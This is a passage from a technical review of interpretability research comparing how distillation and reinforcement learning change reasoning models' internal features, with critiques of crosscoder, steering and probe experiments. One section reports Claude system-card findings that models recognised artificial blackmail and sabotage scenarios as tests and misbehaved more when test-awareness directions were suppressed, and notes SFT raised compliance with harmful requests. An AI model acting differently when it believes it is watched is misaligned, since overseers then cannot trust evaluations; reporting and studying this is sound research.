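The crosscoder results do support the more limited claim that, under two common training recipes, SFT changed middle-layer activations on reasoning text more than RL did. This held for three starting models, and the L1 penalty is unlikely to have reversed the order. Venhoff and colleagues also found that steering closed far more of the accuracy gap for purely RL-trained models than for distilled ones, which is consistent with RL changing the model less. But the crosscoders don't show how many of the SFT latents are new features,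 or that RL added none.

### Change over five checkpoints

Shi and colleagues saved each model after every fifth of the training pass to see when the features appear. For each checkpoint, they trained a separate crosscoder on that checkpoint and the base model. They then listed the 50 latents with the highest NRN in each crosscoder and counted how many appeared in more than one list. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early in training, and the order of the latents changed little. Lists from neighbouring RL checkpoints had almost nothing in common until near the end. They conclude that SFT forms its features early and then adjusts their strength, whereas RL keeps replacing them.

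This conclusion requires matching latents across separately trained crosscoders, whose indices do not normally correspond, and Shi and colleagues do not explain how they matched them. If they matched by index, the heavy overlap for SFT suggests that the crosscoders were related, since unrelated ones would share almost no latents. All five may have started from the same random weights and processed the text in the same order, in which case the overlap is some evidence that the SFT model's activations settled early.

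A simpler explanation for the turnover in RL is noise from retraining the crosscoder. If retraining shifts each NRN by about 0.02, an SFT latent at 0.95 stays far ahead of the thousands near 0.5 and remains in the top 50. But if the top RL latents lie around 0.60, with hundreds of others just below them, the same shifts would produce a new top 50 each time, even if the model had not changed. RL gives few latents an extreme NRN, so its ranking is especially vulnerable to noise. Training two crosscoders with different seeds on the same RL checkpoint, and matching latents by their decoder directions, would measure how much turnover the method itself creates.

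### Latents chosen to explain generalization

Shi and colleagues then looked for the features behind RL's better scores outside mathematics. They avoided marker words such as "Wait" and selected latents by their activity on items that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They took each model's activation at the final token and encoded it separately, using only that model's part of the crosscoder's encoder. A latent's score on a benchmark is its average difference in activation over these items:

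scoreᵢ = mean(fᵢʳ − fᵢᵇ)

Here r stands for the RL model and b for the base. For each of the five benchmarks outside mathematics, the researchers kept latents that scored more than 20% of the highest score. The overlap between these lists reached 80% or more. They call the latents common to all five lists "generalization-controlling features", and found 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The overlap between benchmarks may come from the encoder. Suppose both models have the same activation, and a latent's encoder gives 2 with the RL weights and 1 with the base weights. With a bias of zero, the latent scores 1 even though the models don't differ. It would get this score on every benchmark where such activations occur, so it would look independent of the task. Computing the same scores on items that both models answered correctly would show whether the selected latents are related to generalization.

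The latents could also represent something more ordinary, such as readiness to choose an option. The final token of a multiple-choice prompt comes just before the answer, so a latent that leads the model to choose an option would help on all five benchmarks. Answer completeness was a similar confound in Nagilla and colleagues' experiment.

To test the latents causally, Shi and colleagues set them to zero in the RL model and, separately, to a high value of 3.0 in the base model. They scored both interventions only on items that the base model had got wrong and the RL model had got right. They also included two benchmarks that had not been used in the selection, LogiQA for logic and PIQA for physical common sense. The last column of the table gives the gain the base model would show if an intervention simply made it switch every answer to another option at random.

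| Benchmark | Zeroing in RL model (4B, 7B) | Amplifying in base model (4B, 7B) | Random switching in base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2, −21.9 | +36.3, +12.5 | +33 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9, −24.4 | +36.0, +24.4 | +25 |
| HeadQA | −21.2, −23.8 | +21.2, +14.3 | +25 to +33 |
| SciQ | −14.0, −44.4 | +38.0, +55.6 | +33 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3, −20.0 | +33.3, +40.0 | +33 |
| LogiQA (not used for selection) | −24.5, −24.0 | +23.3, +24.0 | +33 |
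| PIQA (not used for selection) | −17.6, −11.8 | +28.2, +32.9 | +100 |

Before any intervention, the RL model answers every item correctly and the base model answers every item incorrectly, so accuracy can only fall in the RL model and rise in the base model. It did so in all fourteen interventions on each model. The drop in the RL model's accuracy measures how often its answers changed. On PIQA, which has two options, the rise in the base model's accuracy measures the same thing, because any change from a wrong answer gives the right one.

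Amplification beat random switching in five of the fourteen cases, most clearly on SciQ with Qwen2.5-7B. Even this is not decisive, because the correct answer may often have been the base model's second choice, and a disturbance that merely weakened its first choice would then succeed more than a third of the time. The SciQ results for that model, 44.4% and 55.6%, match four ninths and five ninths, so the sample may have been very small. Shi and colleagues do not give the number of items. On the two benchmarks not used in the selection, no gain exceeded what random switching could produce.

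Shi and colleagues do not report a control with random latents, the most direct way to rule out a general disturbance as the cause. They also don't report the effect on whole benchmarks, so amplifying the latents could have introduced as many errors as it corrected. They did not intervene on the SFT models either. If the same latents were just as active in those models, the latents could not explain why RL generalized better.

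The interventions show that the selected latents can influence multiple-choice answers. They don't support the conclusion that the base model already has the circuitry for generalization and only needs a control signal to activate it. That remains possible, but an arbitrary disturbance could have produced most of the same results.

### Irrelevant numbers in mathematics problems

Another controlled comparison tested behaviour instead of features. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B by distillation and another with GRPO, both on OpenR1-Math-220k, a set of mathematics problems with R1's solutions. They then tested both models on MATH-500 and on a version that added one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem. For example, a question about the values of a function f also stated that a = 7 and b = −5, although neither letter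 appeared in the function.

A model that works from the structure of the problem should ignore such additions. The researchers measured the relative loss of accuracy:

Δ = (accuracy on the original − accuracy with additions) / accuracy on the original

The distilled model scored higher on the original problems, but the RL-trained model scored higher once the irrelevant conditions were added. Fu and colleagues conclude that much of what distillation added was reliance on spurious cues, which are properties of a problem that correlate with the answer without determining it.

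The reversal is a stronger result than a difference in Δ alone, because it can't be due to the distilled model having more accuracy to lose. But a distilled model may also fail because it examines every number it is given and reaches the tests' 24,000-token limit before it answers. Ren and colleagues found that a 1.7B model trained on long traces often copied the length of those traces but not their usefulness, in one case checking the same three numbers dozens of times until it reached the limit. Counting the unfinished answers would help distinguish distraction from reliance on a false cue.

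RL can reduce this weakness in a distilled model. Fu and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which other developers had trained from it with GRPO. RL improved accuracy on both versions of the problems and narrowed the gap between them, but the gap remained substantial. The researchers suggest that the weakness distillation introduces is partly irreversible. One pair of models is little evidence for that, because a longer RL run, or one that included problems with irrelevant conditions, might have narrowed the gap further. When the researchers applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not been trained on reasoning traces, Δ fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps.

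Fu and colleagues also tested whether models use their written reasoning. They replaced it with random reasoning, which should change the answer, and separately added a hint such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong, which should not change the answer. A model passed on a task if only the random reasoning had a statistically significant effect. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B passed on three of six tasks, the same number as the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while QwQ-32B passed on five. They credit RL for QwQ-32B's higher score, but its training also included SFT.

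GRPO raised the number of tasks that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct passed from one to four, although the average effect of the wrong hint fell only from 7.5% to 5.5%. Whether a model passes also depends on the size of the test set. Before RL, a hint effect of 3.1% counted as a failure on LogiQA, which had 600 questions, while 3.8% counted as a pass on FOLIO, which had 204. The modest changes in the hint effects are therefore more informative than the number of passes.

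### A matched comparison in which distillation did better

RL's advantage in Shi and colleagues' experiment may also depend on how long the SFT models trained. Ren and colleagues used the same teacher, Qwen3-32B, but trained several base models for eight passes instead of one, on about 20,000 of its mathematics solutions. Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 41.8% to 28.3% after 20 steps, then rose to 63.3% by the end of training. Its answers on MATH-500 grew from about 1,100 tokens to 22,700, then shrank to 5,300. The model seems to copy the length of the traces first and learn to use them later.

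Their results for Qwen3-4B-Base, which Shi and colleagues also used, are the most relevant here:

| Benchmark (% correct) | Base | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 77.1 | 86.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 14.6 | 23.9 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 35.5 | 55.6 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.6 | 18.1 | 24.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 49.2 | 40.4 | 47.7 |

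After one pass, this model had improved on two of the four benchmarks outside mathematics and got worse on the other two. After eight, it had improved on three and nearly recovered on the fourth. More steps alone do not explain this, because Qwen3-14B-Base scored 59.9% on GPQA Diamond after eight passes over 2,500 examples but 46.8% after one pass over 20,000, with 640 steps and the same batch size in both runs. Shi and colleagues' SFT crosscoders may therefore describe models that had taken on the style of the traces but not yet learned to use it well outside mathematics.

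Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO. Both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same problems, batch size, maximum answer length and number of updates (640). They tried two versions of GRPO, one that rewarded the required format only in correct answers and one that rewarded it in all answers.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Base | SFT | GRPO, format reward if correct | GRPO, format reward always |
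|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 19.7 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.8 | 63.3 | 51.2 | 49.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 74.4 | 70.9 | 69.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 69.7 |

SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, three of them outside mathematics. Results were mixed on general abilities such as following instructions and answering truthfully. SFT on reasoning therefore doesn't have to reduce performance in other fields, at least with a capable base model, a good teacher and enough training.

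The comparison does not establish that SFT is better than RL, because the runs used the same number of updates but different amounts of computation. Ren and colleagues also warn that GRPO is sensitive to reward design. Their GRPO runs barely improved on AIME 2024, so better-tuned RL might have done much more. SFT also made the model less safe, raising the share of harmful requests it fully carried out from 20.0% to 53.7%. When the model trained on the same solutions without the long deliberation, the share was 23.3%. Ren and colleagues do not report this figure for GRPO.

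The teacher and the base model matter too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the same teacher and the same two learning rates as Shi and colleagues, and nearly the same problems, but started from Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. SFT lowered Gemma's scores on every benchmark outside mathematics and Qwen's on many of them, but on GPQA Diamond the Qwen SFT model beat the Qwen RL models. RL also caused forgetting on some tasks, and on many of these it raised one model's score and lowered the other's. Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen lost less from SFT because the teacher came from the same model family.

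Nobody has yet applied a crosscoder to a pair of models like Ren and colleagues', in which the SFT model generalized better than the RL model. If SFT still produced far more one-sided latents in such a pair, a large change in features could not explain why a model forgets, and Shi and colleagues' explanation of RL's advantage would need revising.

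## What do RL-trained checkpoints show when compared with their base alone?

When Shi and colleagues trained SFT and RL models on the same mathematics problems, few latents were specific to the RL model, but the base models could already solve some of the problems. RL can also teach a model to write something it otherwise never writes, such as a request to an external program in a fixed format. The best evidence that RL adds a feature comes from a model trained to do this.

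### A latent for calling tools

Shportko and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained with RL to call tools. Each prompt lists a few tools, such as functions that split or flatten a list, and asks the model to think and then write a tool call between special markers. The tool-correctness score checks whether the name in the response roughly matches a tool on the list, so it measures how readily the model calls a listed tool more than how well it chooses the right one.

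They trained 48 crosscoders on equal numbers of general web texts and tool-use examples. Twelve were plain crosscoders, and 36 had a set of latents dedicated to each model. To find latents for tool use, they ranked the RL-only latents by how much more strongly each fired on tool-use text than on general text. In one layer-13 crosscoder, seven latents qualified, and latent 136 ranked first.

They steered the RL model by amplifying this latent wherever it was already active:

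**h**′ = **h** + (α − 1) f **d**

Here f is the latent's activation and **d** is its decoder vector for the RL model. With α = 32, the latent contributes 32 times its normal amount, and tokens where it is inactive are unchanged. This raised tool correctness by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). Amplifying all seven latents did no better.

In one example, the unsteered model replied that the request was unclear and asked for details. After steering, it made up a user's question about splitting a list of five numbers into pairs, then wrote a valid call to the right function. The latent fires mainly on the markers around tool calls and responses, and Shportko and colleagues describe it as a detector of this template. Amplifying it seems to make the model follow the template whether or not there is a task.

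The researchers steered only the RL model, so it is unknown whether the same direction would make the base model call tools. The 65 points are the best result from many combinations of steering strength and number of latents, and the researchers did not repeat the test on new prompts. They also did not look for a prompt that would make the base model use tools, and they do not claim that it lacks the ability.

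The dedicated sections made the effect easier to find but did not make it larger. In a plain crosscoder, amplifying the best single latent added 47.5 points, and amplifying 33 latents added 70. The two designs did not differ significantly across all the combinations tested (p = 0.51). In the crosscoder with dedicated sections, amplifying 38 shared latents added 62.5 points, so the signal for tool use is not confined to the RL-only latents.

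### Reconstructions that improve the model

All 48 crosscoders raised the RL model's tool correctness when it ran on their reconstructions of its activations, from 19% to an average of 50.1%. The base model's average score also rose, from 0% to 6.8%, without any change to its weights. A faithful reconstruction would have left each model's behaviour unchanged.

Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only a few latents per token filters out noise that interferes with tool calls. Alternatively, because half of the training text consisted of tool-use examples, the dictionary may represent typical tool calls best and pull other activations towards them. Under either explanation, the model calls tools more readily with reconstructed activations than with its own, so a latent's importance in the reconstruction could differ from its importance in the model.

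These gains also make latent 136 look less special. The best crosscoder raised the RL model's score by 64 points through reconstruction alone, almost as much as steering with latent 136 did. The model seems to switch to calling tools when its activations are disturbed in several different ways. Amplifying random directions of the same size would show how much of the steering effect is due to latent 136.

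The base model's gain is harder to interpret. The model began to name listed tools in ordinary prose, but it never produced the required format with any of the 48 crosscoders. Shportko and colleagues conclude that shared latents carry part of the choice of tool, while the format depends on narrow RL-specific latents. However, a crosscoder's encoder normally takes activations from both models as input. If it did so in this test, the base model's activations were rebuilt from latents that partly reflected the RL model's activations. The base model would then have received information it had not computed itself, and the 6.8% would be weak evidence of its own abilities. Running the encoder on the base model's activations alone would show whether the gain depends on the RL model's activations.

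Dedicated sections should reduce such leakage, because the RL-only latents cannot write to the base model. The base model gained 6.1 points with dedicated sections and 8.9 with plain crosscoders, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

### What easy and hard problems strengthen

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracks features through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on math competition problems. It classed a problem as easy if the base model solved it in all eight attempts, medium if in only some, and hard if in none.

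The study tracked features with a temporal SAE, whose training encourages some latents to stay stable from one token to the next. It trained this SAE on layer 16 of the final checkpoint from RL on all the problems, then applied it unchanged to earlier checkpoints and to models trained on only one difficulty level. It scored each latent with ReasonScore, which Galichin and colleagues based on reasoning words.

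The table shows the average score on five mathematics benchmarks after training on each group. The example features come from separate runs, each trained on a single problem.

| Training problems | Average score | Examples of strengthened features |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9% | – |
| All | 37.6% | – |
| Easy | 33.6% | "=" before a result; "There" in "There are 9 such numbers" |
| Medium | 38.1% | "Substituting", "Simplifying"; "we", "find" |
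| Hard | 31.9% | "Therefore", "so"; "is" |

RL training on easy problems strengthened features for quick calculation and for stating an answer, and weakened those for longer deliberation. Training on medium-difficulty problems strengthened features for both calculation and multi-step work, and suppressed relatively few. Training on hard problems suppressed the most features, including the calculation features that training on easy problems had strengthened.

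Yet hard problems also seemed to create the most new features. The study counted latents whose ReasonScore rose strongly with only one level of difficulty, and found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard. It names five of the 35 that have a clear meaning, such as one that promotes "implies" and "conclude" and another that promotes "denote" and "assume". It describes most of the others as statistical artifacts.

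The study interprets these five as parts of advanced proof, but it treats "Therefore" and "so" in the single-problem runs as filler. Sound and unsound proofs use the same connectives, so we can't tell from the words alone which reading is right. Training on hard problems raised the average score by only one point, so it is doubtful that the model learned much about proof.

RL on one of the hard problems instead made the model much more likely to answer without showing its working, which it could already do. The problem is a geometry question that requires several steps, but one of the model's attempts consisted only of the correct answer, 40, in a box. Training on this problem alone cut the average response from 511 tokens to 46 and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.0% to 48.4%.

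The study's strongest claim is that RL built some behaviours from scratch. The evidence is 13 latents in the run on all the problems, whose ReasonScores were near zero in the first checkpoints and clearly positive by the end, after 58 steps. One fires on "The final answer is" followed by a box, another on the openings of structured solutions such as "Identify the condition", and a third on "we can write".

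This evidence does not show that the base model lacks these features. A latent with a ReasonScore near zero favours reasoning words no more than other words, but it can still be active. The base model also solved 65.0% of MATH-500, so it must often have given its final answer in a form the checker could read. If each checkpoint processed its own responses, a latent for the boxed-answer phrase would rise just because the phrase became more common. Running the base model on the final model's responses would show whether it already has these features.

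The study also used the features in training. It gave more weight to tokens that preceded large changes in the reasoning latents, and used those latents' activity as a substitute reward when all eight attempts at a problem got the same result. The average score was 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on all the problems. But the paper elsewhere reports 37.6% for ordinary training, so most of this gain could be variation between runs.

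### A small number of decisive tokens

If RL mainly makes existing behaviour more likely, the base and RL models should agree on most tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-32B and two RL-trained versions of it. One was trained with SimpleRL, which uses GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the base model. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops this penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

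They ran each RL model's responses through both that model and the base model, and compared the next-token probabilities p and q at every position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

The divergence is 0 if the two models agree completely and about 0.69 if they have no likely token in common. If the base model gives two continuations probabilities of 60% and 40% and RL reverses them, the divergence is only 0.02. Reversing 80% and 20% gives 0.19, which is above the study's threshold of 0.1 for a large difference.

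On AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Agreement on most tokens is unsurprising, since much of a solution consists of copied numbers and predictable notation. But a version of the same base model trained with SFT diverged at many more positions, so fine-tuning does not always produce such sparse changes.

To test whether the few divergent positions matter, Meng and colleagues had one model write the response and the other choose the token wherever the divergence was large. The table gives the number of tokens this changed per response and the accuracy on AIME 2024 before and after.

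| RL model | Swap | Tokens changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL tokens into the base model's response | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens into the RL model's response | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO | RL tokens into the base model's response | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens into the RL model's response | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

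A small share of tokens therefore accounts for the whole gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was decisive. However, the procedure consulted the RL model at every token to decide where to swap, and with DAPO the RL model supplied 280 tokens of each solution.

A new feature could also produce sparse changes in output. For example, a model that has learned to call tools may differ from its base mostly at the token that opens the call, and a new latent could cause that difference. The base model's probability for the RL model's top-ranked token is better evidence of whether RL added a feature. At the divergent positions, that token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's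 did.

RL thus mostly changed how these models rank continuations that were already plausible under the base model. Meng and colleagues caution that the rare cases where RL promoted an unlikely token may still matter, since they were more common in the stronger model. The experiment also cannot show what produces the new ranking, which could be a new feature that detects promising approaches or a stronger response to an existing one.

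### Detecting errors throughout RL training

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for such a change in what a model represents. They examined 13 RL checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, from training step 200 to step 2,600. They took grade-school problems that the model had solved correctly and planted an arithmetic error in an early step of the solution, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to detect from the model's activations at a later step whether there had been an error.

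The probe's AUC for this type of error stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across checkpoints, and the results for two other types were just as flat. If RL had given the model a clearer representation of mistakes, the AUC should have risen. At the embedding layer the probe was no better than chance, so it was not simply detecting the wrong number.

As a check on the method, Bangera and Gupta trained a second probe to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. It reached an AUC of 0.93 at the final answer but was close to chance on the reasoning steps. They conclude that RL changed the model's output but not its representation of arithmetic errors.

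However, performance improved little, so there was little for changes in the model's internals to explain. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is three more problems out of 128. The series also has no checkpoint from before RL, so anything that changed in the first 200 steps would not show up. The model had already learned to follow instructions by then.

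Some of the probes had almost no room to improve. In a follow-up with more examples, the average AUC at layer 6 was 0.98, so a sharper representation would barely have raised it. A probe also shows only that the information is present. RL could have taught the model to act on an error signal the base model already had, without changing the probe's score. These results neither support nor exclude this kind of reuse.

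### Snapshots of Claude during post-training

Anthropic has compared features across the training of much larger models, also from 2025. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training (the stages after pretraining). They checked that it reconstructed other snapshots equally well, then measured which features became more active between an early snapshot and the final model. The *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* reports a similar analysis.

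| Text | Features that grew in Sonnet 4.5 | Features that grew in Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone | Machine-generated text; rationalism and AI safety | Narrative storytelling |
| Scenarios that tempt it to sabotage research | Fake or suspicious content | Narrative storytelling |
| Tests of whether it flatters users | Explanatory technical language | Hedging; scientific explanations of supernatural events |
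| Ordinary chat | Chat formatting, such as the start of a user's message | – |

The system cards list these among the features that grew most on each kind of text. Sonnet 4.5's features hardly changed on pretraining documents, so the growth depended on context, as one would expect if post-training taught the model to use existing features in new situations. The large changes on ordinary chat mostly concerned format. A related difficulty, mentioned in a 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, is that many SAE features track only syntax or the particular words that express a decision.

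Features that merely grow can still affect behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 artificial scenarios designed to tempt it, and in more than 80% of them it said it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed directions related to fakeness, fiction or testing, it said this less often, and suppressing some of these directions made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features of the same size caused no misbehaviour. But in an earlier snapshot, the features that had grown were only weak predictors of which responses would be misaligned.

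These comparisons cover post-training as a whole, so the changes cannot be attributed to RL alone. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also monitored selected features on transcripts from RL. Features for deception and for recognising tests did not grow substantially, but a feature for blunt speech did. That growth may be a side effect of training against flattery. Anthropic says it is unclear what the growth in storytelling features means.

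The SAE's dictionary would lack any feature that arose after the model snapshot it was trained on. The stable reconstruction error suggests that post-training created no large new group of features, but a rare new feature, such as a detector for a new tool format, would hardly affect that error.

### When RL adds a feature and when it reweights old ones

The tool-use and mathematics results may differ because of how often the base model already produces the rewarded behaviour. If a useful step appears in, say, 20% of attempts, RL can make it common by modestly strengthening whatever already leads to it. If a behaviour is almost absent, RL has to reinforce the few attempts where it happens to occur over many updates, which gives a direction devoted to the new behaviour more opportunity to form. Qwen2.5-32B usually ranked the RL model's preferred token among its top three, whereas Qwen2.5-3B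 did not produce the required tool format on any of 100 prompts.

Even the tool format may not be entirely new to the base model. The prompts spell out the markers, so the base model probably represents them in some way. RL could have amplified that representation and connected it to the decision to write a call. A dedicated section cannot show whether this happened, but applying latent scaling to latent 136 on these prompts could.

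The length of training may matter as much as the task. The study of problem difficulty used 58 training steps, and the OLMo-2 checkpoints end at step 2,600. In R1-Zero, "wait" became frequent only after step 8,000. Short RL runs could appear only to reweight existing features because they stop before new ones can form. No one has published a crosscoder comparison across a run as long as R1-Zero's.

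## Can a base model be steered into performing like its distilled or RL-trained version?

Most of the comparisons so far look inside a finished reasoning model for what training changed. Venhoff and colleagues instead add a few interpretable parts to the base model and measure how much of the reasoning model's accuracy this recovers, a method called constructive model diffing. If the parts recover most of it, they probably capture most of what training changed.

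A crosscoder did not suit their hypothesis because it finds differences that appear as individual directions in the activations. They suspected that a reasoning model mainly learns a rule for when to calculate, check a result or set a subgoal. Such a rule coordinates steps across a whole solution and may not correspond to any one direction. They therefore divided the difference into mechanisms, the kinds of reasoning step a model can carry out, and heuristics, the rules for when to use each one.

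### Sorting sentences into kinds of step

To find the mechanisms, they had the reasoning models answer about 12,100 MMLU-Pro questions, which produced about 430,000 sentences of reasoning. They averaged a model's activations over the tokens of each sentence and trained an SAE on the averages, with at most three latents active per sentence. Each SAE had only 5 to 50 latents, so each latent had to cover a broad group of sentences, which made the SAE work much like a clustering method.

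A language model then named each latent after reading the 100 sentences that activated it most and 100 random ones from its group. Other language models graded each set of categories on whether the descriptions were clear enough to sort sentences by, how well the sentences fitted, and how distinct the categories were. Venhoff and colleagues tried six layers and ten dictionary sizes per model and settled on 5 to 15 categories, beyond which the grades improved little. For their earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), they had chosen the behaviours by hand after reading 100 of R1's reasoning chains.

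The categories differ between the two kinds of training. ORZ-7B's ten include listing the given data, recalling standard equations, carrying out calculations and stating conclusions. None of the categories for the three smallest ORZ models is about doubt or self-correction. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has fifteen categories, including acknowledging uncertainty, validating a step just taken and "reevaluation signals", whose top example is "Wait, but wait." Base models routinely take steps like ORZ-7B's but rarely express uncertainty, validate a step or reevaluate. An ORZ model might still check itself occasionally, since a dictionary this small could merge those checks with other steps.

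The researchers trained an SAE with 15 latents on ORZ-7B five times to test whether the categories depend on the random seed. On average, 93.3% of the latents in one run matched a latent in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and this ranged from 80% to 100% across pairs of runs. A person also labelled the 15 categories without seeing the language model's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed fully on eight categories and partly on six. Both checks used an SAE with 15 latents, whereas the steering experiment with ORZ-7B used one with ten.

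The match across seeds may also be less impressive than it looks. Venhoff and colleagues mention that latents within one dictionary had cosine similarities close to 1. If so, two latents with different meanings would easily pass the 0.7 threshold. But the remark may be a mistake, because it is hard to reconcile with the average similarity of only 0.89 between matched latents from different runs.

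### Building the hybrid model

The next step is to find a steering vector that makes the base model carry out each kind of step. The reasoning model writes solutions to 9,794 problems, mostly in mathematics and science, and the base model reads them. Wherever the base model's top prediction differs from the token the reasoning model wrote, the position becomes a training example. The SAE reads the reasoning model's activation there, and its strongest latent gives the category c. The base model's residual stream is then shifted, at about 37% of the way through the network:

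**h**′ = **h** + α꜀(**h**) **v**꜀

Here **v**꜀ is a fixed vector for the category, and α꜀ is a strength that a small network computes from the base model's own activation. Training adjusts the vectors and the small network to make the reasoning model's token more probable, without changing the base model's weights. Because results varied between runs, the researchers trained three sets of vectors for each pair of models and kept the set that performed best on 788 separate questions.

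The finished hybrid generates text one token at a time:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the base model writes its next token while steered with that category's vector.

One problem asks for the largest value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for all x between 0 and 1. Base Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong. The hybrid built with ORZ-32B first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17. Steering affected about 12% of the hybrid's tokens, mainly in the categories for performing calculations and breaking the problem down. None of the six categories used was for checking.

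### How much of the gap the hybrids recover

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids for nine pairs of models and tested them on GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,000 other competition problems. The gap recovered is

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

where each term is an accuracy. The four ORZ models, from 0.5B to 32B, averaged about 76%, and the published average for the four distilled models is 11%. The two smallest distilled pairs recovered essentially nothing and the 14B and 32B pairs about 15% to 20%. The average of the four is therefore closer to 8.5%, and 11% fits only if QwQ-32B, at about 20%, is included. The contrast with RL is large either way.

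The pairs differ in more than training, so the cleanest comparison is between the three models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH-500, the base model solved 61.1%, the hybrid with ORZ-32B solved 81.8%, and ORZ-32B solved 95.8%. The hybrid therefore recovered about 60% of the gap between the base model and ORZ-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training after the base | Tokens steered | Gap recovered | Gap recovered in an earlier version of the paper |
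|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL only | 12.2% | 60% | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on R1's samples | 23.4% | 14.8% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 22.7% | 14.3% | 91% |

Sampling error on 500 problems is a few percentage points of accuracy, far too small to explain the difference between 60% and 15%. The share of tokens steered, which shows how often the two models disagreed, was 5% to 12% across all the ORZ pairs and 12% to 24% across all the distilled pairs. The distilled hybrids therefore received more steering but gained less from it.

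The steering vectors also reached a much lower loss on held-out problems for the ORZ models. The researchers describe this as an independent finding, but the hybrids use the same vectors, and some of the difference probably existed before steering. For example, if the base model gives an RL-trained model's token a probability of 20% and a distilled model's token 2%, the losses start at 1.6 and 3.9. The drop in loss from steering would be a fairer measure than the final loss.

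From these results, Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms the base model already has, while distillation adds new ones. In a summary for general readers, they say distillation teaches "genuinely new skills".

### How the conclusion changed

The earlier version of the paper covered only the four distilled models and QwQ-32B, which it treated as the RL example. It concluded that RL teaches a model when to use existing abilities and suggested that distillation may mostly do the same. The final version reverses the suggestion about distillation.

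A later abstract by Venhoff and colleagues counted five RL-trained and four distilled models. The final version has four of each and classifies QwQ-32B separately as a mixed model, which fits its model card. This removed a low value from the RL group, but the contrast between the two groups doesn't depend on the reclassification. Including QwQ-32B would lower the RL average from 76% to about 65%.

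The results for the same pairs changed much more. QwQ-32B's recovery on MATH-500 fell from 91% to 14.3%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's from 57.1% to 14.8%. One likely reason is that the reasoning model no longer helps choose the tokens. In the earlier version, the hybrid tried several steering strengths at a position and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. In the final version, the small network sets the strength from the base model's activation alone. The prompt and the training of the vectors also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to one cause, but it shows that gap recovery depends heavily on how the hybrid is built.

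The earlier version also included ablations of the hybrid with QwQ-32B. The hybrid then had a general steering vector as well as the category-specific ones, and the researchers kept the general vector in all three tests.

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base Qwen2.5-32B | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector, with random vectors for the categories | 77.2% |
| General vector, with categories chosen at random | 77.8% |
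| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% |

The general vector alone accounts for 13.4 of the hybrid's 21 points, and it carries no information about which kind of step to take, so most of the improvement in this test did not depend on using the right mechanism at the right time. The researchers take these results as evidence that the hybrid needs both the right vectors and the right timing, but that is true only of the remaining seven points or so.

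### Does RL teach a model when to reason?

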